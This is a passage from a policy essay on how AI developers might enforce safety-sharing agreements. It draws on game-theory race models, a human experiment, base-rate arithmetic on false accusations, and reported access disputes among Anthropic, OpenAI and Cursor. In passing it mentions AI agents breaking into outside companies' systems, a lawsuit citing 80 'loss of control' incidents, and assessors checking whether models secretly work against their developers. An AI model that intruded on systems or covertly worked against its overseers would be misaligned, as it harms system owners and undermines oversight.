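In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported much less encouraging results from a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. When participants could punish each other, those in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 units, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Some of this was probably revenge by free riders against cooperators they suspected of punishing them. Such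 punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

These punishments are more like fines than like withholding, because the punisher takes away something the other person already has. Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak compared withholding with punishment in *Winners Don't Punish* (2008) by letting players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma either stop cooperating or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the highest earners rarely used it. That favours withholding over costly punishment, at least between two partners who will meet again.

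B could still retaliate if A withholds cooperation, but it is less likely to do so if its managers accept that they broke the agreement. A therefore has a practical reason to cite the exact clause. These experiments used small sums and individual people. A company may react more calmly because its lawyers review the letter first, or less calmly because its executives do not want to look weak.

A public response might also influence other developers. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, simulated a population playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which some players gave up additional payoff to advertise that they had punished a defector. Cooperation increased, even when punishing greatly reduced the punisher's payoff. The result depends on a type of defector that notices the warning and cooperates with the punisher out of fear, and nobody knows whether AI companies behave this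 way. A developer that follows the rules on countermeasures also cannot withhold safety cooperation to make an example of B, though it may welcome the influence on other developers.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and various co-authors have modelled competition between AI developers that can cut corners on the safety of their own systems. None of the models includes a decision to withhold safety data, and a developer that responds in kind does so by relaxing its own safeguards. The models are still useful here because they show when a rival stands to lose from a conditional response.

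Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out the basic race in *To regulate or not*. Two developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize, and they share smaller profits on the way. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is *r* if it is unsafe throughout. In some versions, customers may also discover in any round that a product is unsafe and refuse to buy it.

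Each developer follows one of three strategies:

- **Always safe:** it takes every precaution in every round.
- **Always unsafe:** it never takes precautions.
- **Conditionally safe:** it starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move, as in tit-for-tat.

Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. A strategy counts as successful here if it is more likely to spread through a population of always-unsafe developers than the always-unsafe strategy is to spread through a population of developers using it.

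In a short race the prize matters far more than anything else. Let *V* be the prize and *W* the number of steps. An always-safe developer earns *V*/2*W* a round against another safe developer, because they tie, and next to nothing against an unsafe one, because it loses. An always-unsafe developer that avoids disaster earns *sV*/*W* a round against a safe rival and *sV*/2*W* against an unsafe one. Safety therefore succeeds if

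1/2 > (1 − *r*)(*s* + *s*/2), so *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, *r* must be above 78 per cent. The same threshold applies to the conditionally safe strategy. Its first safe move lets the unsafe rival get ahead, and both then move at the same speed, so it loses the prize as an always-safe developer would.

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones once *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent. When *r* is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all be better off safe but end up unsafe, and copying the rival does not change that. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize.

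In a very long race, the profits of each round matter more than the prize, and copying the rival works much better. Han and colleagues' formulas give these figures when the market is worth 4 units a round, safety costs 1 and *s* is 1.5:

| Type of race | Risk at which always safe succeeds | Risk at which conditionally safe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Above 78% | Above 78% |
| Long, with no detection | Above 64% | Above 25% |
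| Long, with a 50% chance of detection each round | Any risk | Above 17% |

Without detection, the conditionally safe developer does well because it denies an unsafe rival its advantage after the first round. With frequent detection, it does worse than the always-safe developer because customers catch it being unsafe when it retaliates. This is a good reason not to answer a rival's recklessness by relaxing one's own safeguards. Withholding a research draft does not have this drawback, since A's own models stay as safe as before.

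The lesson about timing does carry over. A suspension puts little pressure on a partner that expects to win everything before the suspension hurts it. If B believes its next model will decide the market, losing A's research in the spring will matter little to it.

However, Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so they treat unsafe development as the better collective outcome when the risk is low. They also examine disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, but not harm to the public. This is a serious gap, because A can't use any of their thresholds to decide how much danger outsiders should bear.

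The models also assume that any developer may compete with any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead gave a few developers many connections and most only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and they suggest that influencing a well-connected minority could shift the rest. They did not include a conditionally safe strategy. The original assumption is also more realistic for the leading AI companies, which are few enough that most of them compete directly.

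### Penalties, rewards and earlier promises

Of all the race models, the one closest to withholding is in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). It adds a safe developer that slows an unsafe rival in the next round but also slows itself somewhat. The paper lists "refusal to share and collaborate" as one way to slow the rival, along with reporting it to the authorities or the media.

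In the short race, a strong enough penalty removes the whole dilemma. If the punisher gives up all its own speed to stop its rival completely, safety succeeds once the risk reaches 33 per cent, instead of 78 per cent. If the punisher slows both developers by 0.75, half the unsafe speed, the threshold falls only to about 67 per cent.

Refusing to share safety research would hardly have such an effect. If it cuts B's speed by 5 per cent and does A no harm, the bar falls by less than one percentage point by the same calculation. The penalty becomes powerful once it makes the unsafe developer slower than the safe one, because the safe one then wins the prize. If the unsafe speed is 1.5, the penalty must cut it by more than a third. B is unlikely to depend on A's safety research for that much of its progress.

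So A should not expect withholding to stop B from racing. Withholding may still persuade B to send an incident report, because B gives up much less by sending a report than by slowing down its main business.

Han and colleagues compared penalties with rewards, in which a safe developer slows itself down to speed up another safe one. Developers that offer rewards help safety spread but never become common themselves, because an always-safe developer can accept rewards without offering any. Penalties usually reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, except where a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient a great deal, for example when the giver loses 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to a safe partner's normal speed of 1.

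A could also offer B an extra joint project in return for the report, but B already owes it to A, and rewarding B for it might teach B that it can gain by hiding incidents. Rewards make more sense for conduct that no agreement requires, such as a small developer's first contribution to an information-sharing scheme.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if developers can first promise each other to be safe. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then acts unsafely, its partner can slow it down as a penalty, at some loss to itself, or an institution outside the race can do so.

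This mattered most at medium risk, where the most successful developers kept their promises, punished partners that broke theirs, and relaxed their own safeguards when a rival refused to promise. Openly unsafe developers did best at low risk, while at high risk developers were safe without needing a promise.

Unsafe behaviour fell further when a punisher gave up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 unit from a promise-breaker than when it gave up a full unit to do so. When punishers had to give up the full unit, some developers kept promising safety and breaking their word. Punishment by an institution produced similar results to punishment by partners without slowing the partners down, though a penalty half as large worked less well.

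Han and colleagues give some support to the distinction between defection and disappointment, because a penalty aimed only at broken promises reduced unsafe development without punishing developers that had promised nothing. Their result for penalties that also harm the punisher suggests that cancelling the cross-test is a poor way to enforce the agreement if it hurts A as much as B. Delaying a paper would hurt A very little.

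The model leaves out much of the difficulty in A's position. In the model, a promise-breaker's partner sees the unsafe move and can respond in the next round, whereas B hid its incident. The successful strategy also becomes unsafe when a rival refuses to make a promise. A should not copy this, because it puts the public at risk for a decision the public did not make.

### An experiment on falling behind

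In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company competing with one other.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

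The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. In the 10 per cent group, added later, the figure was 64 per cent. The prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices also failed.

The rival's last choice seemed to matter more. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

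The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.11). In an analysis without interactions between the variables, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

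Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. In the type of regression they had planned, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence for copying the rival is still stronger than the evidence for an effect of race position, because copying appeared consistently across their main regressions and fits earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma.

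If companies behave like these players, relaxing safeguards in retaliation could easily start a cycle. The experiment does not show that withholding safety information would do the same, because the players had none to share. But A should allow for the possibility, particularly if B is already behind and could mistake a delayed paper for an attempt to keep it behind.

### When retaliation is no penalty

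The payoffs in this experiment create a more basic problem for reciprocity. In a single round, each player gets 1 unit if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is safe, that player gets 0.6 and the unsafe player gets 2.4. If B is unsafe and A responds in kind, B's payoff falls from 2.4 to 2, which is still twice what it would get if both were safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

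The risk of a setback can change this over the whole race. The expected length is nine rounds, and two players who always make the same choice tie and get 50 units each from the prize. Two safe players therefore expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. Two unsafe players expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 units each before any setback. If the maximum risk is *r*, mutual safety is better when

59 > 68(1 − *r*), so *r* > 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

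That confirms the threshold Fernández Domingos and Han give. They mistakenly told participants to expect ten rounds on average, which would put the threshold at about 14 per cent. The 10 per cent group was below both thresholds, and two unsafe players in that group could expect 61.2 units each, which is more than each of two safe players could expect.

Even when the risk is above 13 per cent, a conditionally safe A may fail to deter B. If B is always unsafe, it gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead while A copies it. B then wins the whole prize and expects 118.4(1 − *r*) units. Unless the risk is above about 50 per cent, that is more than the 59 units B would get from mutual safety.

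Among the strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han modelled, conditional safety became the only stable choice at 90 per cent risk, partly because of an unusual rule that a player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback. A conditionally safe player who meets an unsafe one stays half a step behind, and so avoids that risk. Its expected payoff is 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for each player when both are unsafe. A real company that relaxed its safeguards in second place could still have an accident, so this result is a poor reason for copying an unsafe rival.

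### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Researchers disagree about which game best describes the AI race. Askell and colleagues started from the prisoner's dilemma but thought that trust and shared benefits could turn it into a stag hunt. Katja Grace, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), objected that people too readily assume an arms race. If advanced AI would destroy everyone, including the company that built it, that company would gain nothing by building it first. Fernández Domingos and Han raised the opposite possibility, that everyone prefers a fast and unsafe race because the private risks are small.

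Their own payoffs cover several of these games. If each player must choose at the start between always safe and always unsafe, the game depends on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Game | What each player prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock | Unsafe, and both are better off if both are unsafe |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe, though both would be better off if both were safe |
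| 51% to 92% | Stag hunt | Whatever the other player chooses |
| Above 92% | No dilemma | Safe, whatever the other player chooses |

The 10 per cent treatment was Deadlock and the other two were stag hunts, so none of the three was a prisoner's dilemma in this sense. In a stag hunt, a player who trusts the other to be safe has no reason to be unsafe. Reassurance would therefore help more than punishment at high risk, and neither would help much at low risk.

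Some of this disagreement is about facts. A company's view of the game depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, how much of the damage it would bear and how much it would gain by being first. Companies may disagree about all of these, so A may believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma while B believes it is in Deadlock. Harm to outsiders can also make a race terrible for the public without changing the companies' own payoffs.

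The race can be a prisoner's dilemma without safety cooperation being one, and vice versa. B might prefer an all-out race for customers and still want A's alerts about attackers. Withholding works as a penalty only if B prefers mutual safety cooperation to none. Russia may not have had that preference when the American countermeasures failed to restore New START.

A can look for signs of what B wants before it sends the letter. If B's engineers download A's research drafts the day they arrive and ask when the next one is due, delaying the next draft will probably get their attention. If nobody at B has opened the last three drafts, A needs another kind of pressure, such as a payment agreed in advance.

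## Who decides that a partner has defected

In the example, A's letter truthfully accuses B of hiding an incident. A real developer would have to infer this from evidence, such as server logs showing an agent running on B's model inside an outside company's network. Such evidence can mislead, because the agent may have belonged to one of B's customers, or a contractor may be partly at fault. ITPro reported, for example, that "misconfigurations" at the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

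The Frontier Model Forum's published terms don't assign anyone to decide whether the evidence proves a breach. Under an arrangement like this, the decision falls to A, the company with the grievance.

### How often an accusation would be wrong

Suppose that 5 per cent of partners breach their agreement in a given year. A's monitoring catches 90 per cent of those breaches, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the partners that complied. One might expect nine out of ten flagged partners to be guilty. Out of 1,000 partners, however:

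- 50 breach, and the monitoring flags 45 of them.
- 950 comply, and the monitoring flags 95 of them.

A therefore flags 140 partners, of which only 45 have breached:

45/140 ≈ 0.32.

About 68 per cent of A's accusations would be false. Honest partners outnumber defectors by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among honest partners produces most of the accusations. An accusation is still useful evidence, since it raises the probability of a breach from 5 per cent to 32 per cent, but it is far from proof.

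Nobody knows the real figures for AI developers, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Share of flagged partners that breached |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1% of partners breach | 8% |
| 20% of partners breach | 69% |
| Monitoring catches every breach | 34% |
| Monitoring wrongly flags 20% of honest partners | 19% |
| Monitoring wrongly flags 1% of honest partners | 83% |

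A gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching more breaches, which hardly helps. Reducing false alarms usually means checking a suspicion carefully instead of looking for more suspicions.

The problem grows with the number of companies. If six companies each check the other five once a year, they make 30 checks. Even if all six keep every promise, an error rate of 10 per cent produces three false accusations a year on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 4 per cent. Companies that withheld safety cooperation after every accusation would soon be in the cycles of retaliation that such errors cause between tit-for-tat players.

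### The injured developer as judge

These figures assume that A reads its evidence neutrally, which is hard to do when A believes it has lost something and knows only its own side. A may also prefer to withhold its research paper, and a finding of breach would give it a reason to. If these pressures lead A, even in good faith, to suspect twice as many honest partners, about four in five of its accusations will be false.

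B would be no better as a judge, since a company that hides an incident is unlikely to rule against itself. A also has the advantages of knowing what it expected to receive and being able to act the same day, which an arbitrator usually can't.

How sure A needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *G* be the good that a measure does if B has breached, and *L* the harm it does if B has not. If *p* is the probability of a breach, the measure is worth taking when

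*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If a letter of enquiry would do ten times as much good in a real breach as harm in a false alarm, A needs to be only about 9 per cent sure of a breach to send it, so a flag is more than enough. If withholding the paper would do as much harm to an honest partner as good against a dishonest one, A has to be more than 50 per cent sure. If postponing a cross-test would do four times as much harm to an honest partnership as good against a dishonest partner, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure. On these illustrative figures, A can decide alone to write to B, but its own monitoring does not give it sufficient grounds to withhold anything.

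### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access to Claude

Two disputes show what AI companies have done when they judged their own complaints. Both were mainly about commercial access to models. They are reasonable evidence about notice, exceptions and how the accused company reacts, but they cannot show whether suspending safety help gets a partner to cooperate again, or how much it harms outsiders.

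On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. It alleged that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service.

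OpenAI replied that it had used the API to measure progress, not to work on its own code. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relies on reporting by *Wired*, adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it systematically with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

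The companies disagreed mainly about how to classify what OpenAI's staff had done. Testing how Claude handles a prompt about self-harm is a safety evaluation if OpenAI wants to know how safe Claude is, but it begins to look like product development if OpenAI uses the answers to improve GPT-5. Better monitoring could not have settled this, because somebody had to interpret the terms. Anthropic interpreted them itself, and neither Crouse nor The Decoder mentions an arbitrator or advance notice to OpenAI.

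Anthropic did make an exception, saying it would continue to provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse presents this as an assurance about OpenAI specifically, whereas The Decoder writes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. An exception for safety work is a good idea, and it is roughly what a list of protected obligations would require. But this one covered exactly what OpenAI claimed to have been using Claude for. Anthropic therefore either conceded much of OpenAI's defence or relied on a distinction that it alone would draw.

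OpenAI called the decision disappointing but said it respected it, and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API in return. This kind of lenient response did well in the laboratory experiments. It also left Anthropic a way to test OpenAI's models that retaliation in kind would have removed.

Later that month the companies published the results of their 2025 cross-tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* described the collaboration as intriguing so soon after the ban. But the companies had finished testing by early July, before Anthropic announced the ban, so the collaboration is weaker evidence than it seems that safety cooperation survived the dispute. Both companies were still willing to publish after the ban, though either could have refused. No court or arbitrator publicly ruled on whether OpenAI had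 broken the terms.

An earlier cut-off shows how easily a company that is the sole judge of its partners can move from responding to breaches to guarding against competitors. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder describes no breach by Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

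### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A year later OpenAI acted on a similar worry about Cursor, another coding tool. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave SpaceX notice that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because of what Musk's companies had done before. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It does not accuse Cursor of breaking any term.

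According to TechRound, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models and that AI companies generally do this to one another. He admitted the conduct, but it was OpenAI that classified it as a violation. The verdict did not settle whether xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. The trial concerned Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI, which the jury rejected because he had sued too late.

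OpenAI therefore judged the matter alone, as Anthropic had. However, it did not need to prove a breach, because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. Such an exit right spares both companies an argument about who is at fault, but it also lets one of them end the arrangement on suspicion.

OpenAI's procedure was much gentler than Anthropic's appears to have been. OpenAI proposed shutting off access on 12 November, about 75 days away, and said this was the longest notice the contract provided for. It withheld future models, including Astra, but kept supplying the existing ones. Constantin adds in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) that after the shutoff, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices.

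Those developers were outsiders in this dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observed that their 75 days came from "a contract they never saw". European rules that protect customers who switch cloud services might not have helped them either, since the rules don't cover customers whose provider leaves. Losing a warning about an attack could be much worse than losing a coding model, but in both cases the people affected have no say in the decision.

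Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", while Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The threat may not have been very strong, since a partner with good substitutes has little reason to fear withholding. Truell said OpenAI's models handled roughly 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, and Cursor also had SpaceX's own Grok models.

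On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. Reuters (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

This outcome resembles the contract rule on adequate assurance. OpenAI raised a doubt about future performance, allowed time for an answer and continued once it had obtained new protections. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether those protections were the reason it continued. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind and gave almost no details of the safeguards. The article also relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue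 before its stock market listing. The long notice period probably helped whatever the motive, because the companies could negotiate while the service was still running.

### Defining a breach in advance

In 2025 OpenAI defended its use of a rival's model as industry standard. In 2026 Musk told the court, about xAI, that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", but OpenAI treated xAI's conduct as a violation. The cases differ, because comparing one's model with a rival's is not the same as training on the rival's technology. Still, if companies cite common practice to defend themselves and their written terms to accuse others, those terms need to be much clearer.

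A and B could have put a definition like this in their agreement:

> A serious incident occurs when an agent that a party is testing or using enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not it causes damage. The party must report the incident to the other party within 72 hours of discovering it. If the police ask in writing for secrecy, the 72 hours begin when that request ends.

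This answers several questions that A would otherwise have to answer for itself. A customer's agent does not count, a harmless intrusion does, and a police request excuses a delay. But B could avoid the duty by not looking for incidents, because the deadline starts when B discovers one. The agreement would therefore have to require each company to keep records of what its agents do and review them regularly.

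The number of incidents depends heavily on such definitions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges that its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Whether or not a court accepts that count, a partner that had been promised reports of "serious incidents" by OpenAI could not tell whether it should have received one report or 80 without knowing what the promise covered.

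Definitions mainly reduce mistakes of interpretation. They do little to help A find out whether B's agent really entered the system.

### Evidence and a right of reply

The rules on countermeasures already require A to offer negotiations and to call on B to comply. Under a right of reply, A should also send its evidence with the demand, so that B can answer it. In this case, A would give the dates of the intrusion and the technical traces that point to B.

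The 140 flagged partners show why this is worth the delay. Suppose the accused partners reply, and their replies clear 76 of the 95 honest ones, while 5 of the 45 that breached manage to talk their way out. An auditor then inspects the records of those still under suspicion, confirms 38 of the 40 real breaches and gets one honest partner wrong:

| Stage | Breaching partners still suspected | Honest partners still suspected | Share that breached |
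|---|---|---|---|
| After monitoring | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After the reply | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| After the audit | 38 | 1 | 97% |

Under the thresholds suggested earlier, A could withhold the paper after hearing B's reply, but should wait for the audit before postponing the cross-test.

Because of this care, the full procedure catches only 38 of the 50 breaches, or 76 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for monitoring alone. With the earlier payoffs, a proportionate response deters a partner only if A catches at least two breaches in three, so the procedure narrowly meets that threshold. If monitoring alone caught only 70 per cent of breaches, the full procedure would catch about 59 per cent, which is too few. A would then need to rely on a large agreed payment to deter its partner.

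If B doesn't reply, its silence is also evidence. If 30 of the 45 breaching partners ignore the letter but only 5 of the 95 honest ones do, then 30 of the 35 silent partners, or 86 per cent, have breached. Sending a letter with a deadline and withholding the paper only after the deadline passes is therefore fairer than an immediate suspension, even if B never answers.

Sometimes A can't safely show B all its evidence. Some of it may come from an employee of B's who would lose their job if identified, or may reveal how A monitors its partners. A could instead show that evidence to a neutral auditor and give B a summary detailed enough to respond to. A should not withhold cooperation based on evidence that nobody else has examined.

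### Graduated steps

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them tended to use graduated sanctions, which are penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The penalty for a first offence was often surprisingly small. In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards who caught someone breaking the rules on common land could demand cash and sake. Japanese villages kept harsher penalties, such as ostracism and finally banishment, for people who persisted.

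Ostrom thought that a small penalty was often enough because it reminded the offender that others were watching and reassured everyone else that rule-breakers were noticed. A heavy fine on someone with an unusual problem might make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules later.

Graduated steps also make false accusations less harmful. If A starts by asking B's security team an informal question and turns out to be wrong, both companies lose only the time spent on a short conversation. A formal letter comes next, then an audit, then a delay to the paper. By the time A postpones a cross-test, it has had several chances to discover its mistake.

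Two flags are also much stronger evidence than one. If A ran a second check with the same error rates on the 140 flagged partners, it would flag about 40 of the 45 that breached and about 10 of the 95 that did not, so around 81 per cent of those flagged twice would have breached. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which they would not if both relied on the same misleading log.

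In Ostrom's communities, a farmer could see a neighbour taking water out of turn, but A can't see what B's agents are doing. A gentle first penalty is a weak deterrent when the offence is easy to hide, and a single hidden incident may matter far more than a stolen load of firewood. Under Ostrom's principle, penalties depend partly on how serious the offence is, so A need not treat a deliberately concealed break-in as a minor first offence. It can begin with the formal letter and move to the audit within days.

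Ostrom also described a way to keep interested parties out of the judgment. Around Valencia, Spain, a court of officials elected by farmers has settled irrigation disputes for centuries, and the official from the canal concerned takes no part in the decision. The judges know irrigation well. They hear cases without lawyers and decide at once, and the procedure costs the farmers very little.

### Assessors with inside access

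OpenAI has begun to let a few outsiders see the kind of evidence that a fair judge would need. The four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code, training data and information from monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. They can also question the researchers responsible. ITPro describes their tasks:

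| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

None of these tasks includes deciding whether OpenAI has kept a promise to a rival. But Apollo can see behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and records of when OpenAI intervened, which is close to what A would want somebody to check at B.

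A and B could use such assessors without opening their records to each other. Their agreement could let either company ask a narrow question of an assessor inside the other. A might ask whether an agent that B was testing in January entered an outside system, and whether B knew about it by 1 March. The assessor would answer yes, no or unclear, and would disclose nothing else unless B agreed. This would protect B's trade secrets, and A would not have to rely on its own reading of server logs.

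The assessor's independence is the weak point, because B chose its assessors and controls their access, so they may fear losing the work if they rule against B. The companies could reduce this problem by jointly appointing and paying an assessor for a fixed term, so that neither can dismiss it during a dispute. Safety assessments also depend on staff speaking frankly, and staff may become more guarded if their answers could lead to a penalty. It would therefore be better to have one organisation look for safety problems and another judge complaints.

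Even a fully independent assessor can only establish the facts, such as that B knew of the intrusion in January. An arbitrator is better suited to decide whether an intrusion that did no damage was a "serious incident", because that depends on what the agreement means.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that might eventually define defection and judge whether a partner has defected. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). As of the latest detailed reports, from late September, a working group was still considering possible leaders and deciding what the body would do.

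李 gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned functions. SAFA would write rules for incident reports, clarify the laboratories' earlier commitments, support outside testing before a model's release, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided who could join, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's own testing centre. 李 does not list ruling on members' complaints against each other or punishing breaches among SAFA's functions.

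The companies' model for SAFA is FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. It can fine, suspend or expel its members, who can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight as well, but The Information describes the current plan as going ahead without it. Even with FINRA's rulebook, SAFA would have only a small part of FINRA's power if companies could leave whenever they liked and no public authority reviewed its decisions.

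SAFA would still be useful without disciplinary powers. If its rules defined a reportable incident and set a deadline for reporting it, A would no longer be applying its own standard. A and B could also choose from a list of accredited auditors before any dispute begins. The accreditation would have to be independent too. 李 names METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, although some of the people under discussion had not yet been formally approached. METR already assesses OpenAI, so if Barnes became an adviser, she should take no part in accrediting METR or its competitors.

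The body would not cover every partner. Meta shares safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to 李, the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to these competitors. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the underlying problem, and suggested that companies and politicians sometimes create one in response to public concern.

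If SAFA acquired the power to hear complaints, its small size would be another problem. Suppose OpenAI accused Anthropic of hiding an incident. Under Valencia's rule, both companies would step aside, and Google, a direct competitor of both, would be the only founder left to decide. SAFA would need a panel of outside arbitrators with technical advisers. A and B can name such a panel in their own agreement without waiting for SAFA. They should do so while they are still on good terms, because B will have little reason to agree to a panel once it has something to hide.

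## How commercial rivalry and antitrust law affect the justification

A neutral panel can establish that B hid its incident, but it is harder to establish why A is withholding its paper. A and B sell competing models, so A gains time on a competitor if B's engineers have to work out for themselves what is in the paper. It gets this advantage whether or not it cares about incident reports, so when A sends its letter, the panel cannot yet tell whether A is responding sincerely or using the incident as a pretext.

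A bad motive doesn't always make an act wrong. If B broke an express term and the contract lets A suspend its research, A may do so even if it enjoys it. The motive matters mainly because it affects what A will do next. A company that wants the report will resume cooperation when it gets one, but a company trying to get ahead of its rival will keep finding faults in the report.

### When a suspension is profitable

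The earlier payoffs include what each company gets from cooperating, but not the customers it may win when the other falls behind. Suppose that during a suspension A loses 1 unit a month in help and B loses 4 units. If A gains a quarter of a unit in new business for every unit B loses, A breaks even. If A gains half a unit, it comes out 1 unit a month ahead and would prefer that B never sent its report.

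A large developer that suspends cooperation with a small one is especially likely to profit, because it loses little help by doing so. It should therefore choose measures that bring it as little business as possible. Publishing the paper on the planned date also helps, because it prevents A from turning a few weeks' delay into a year's lead.

### Signs of a pretext

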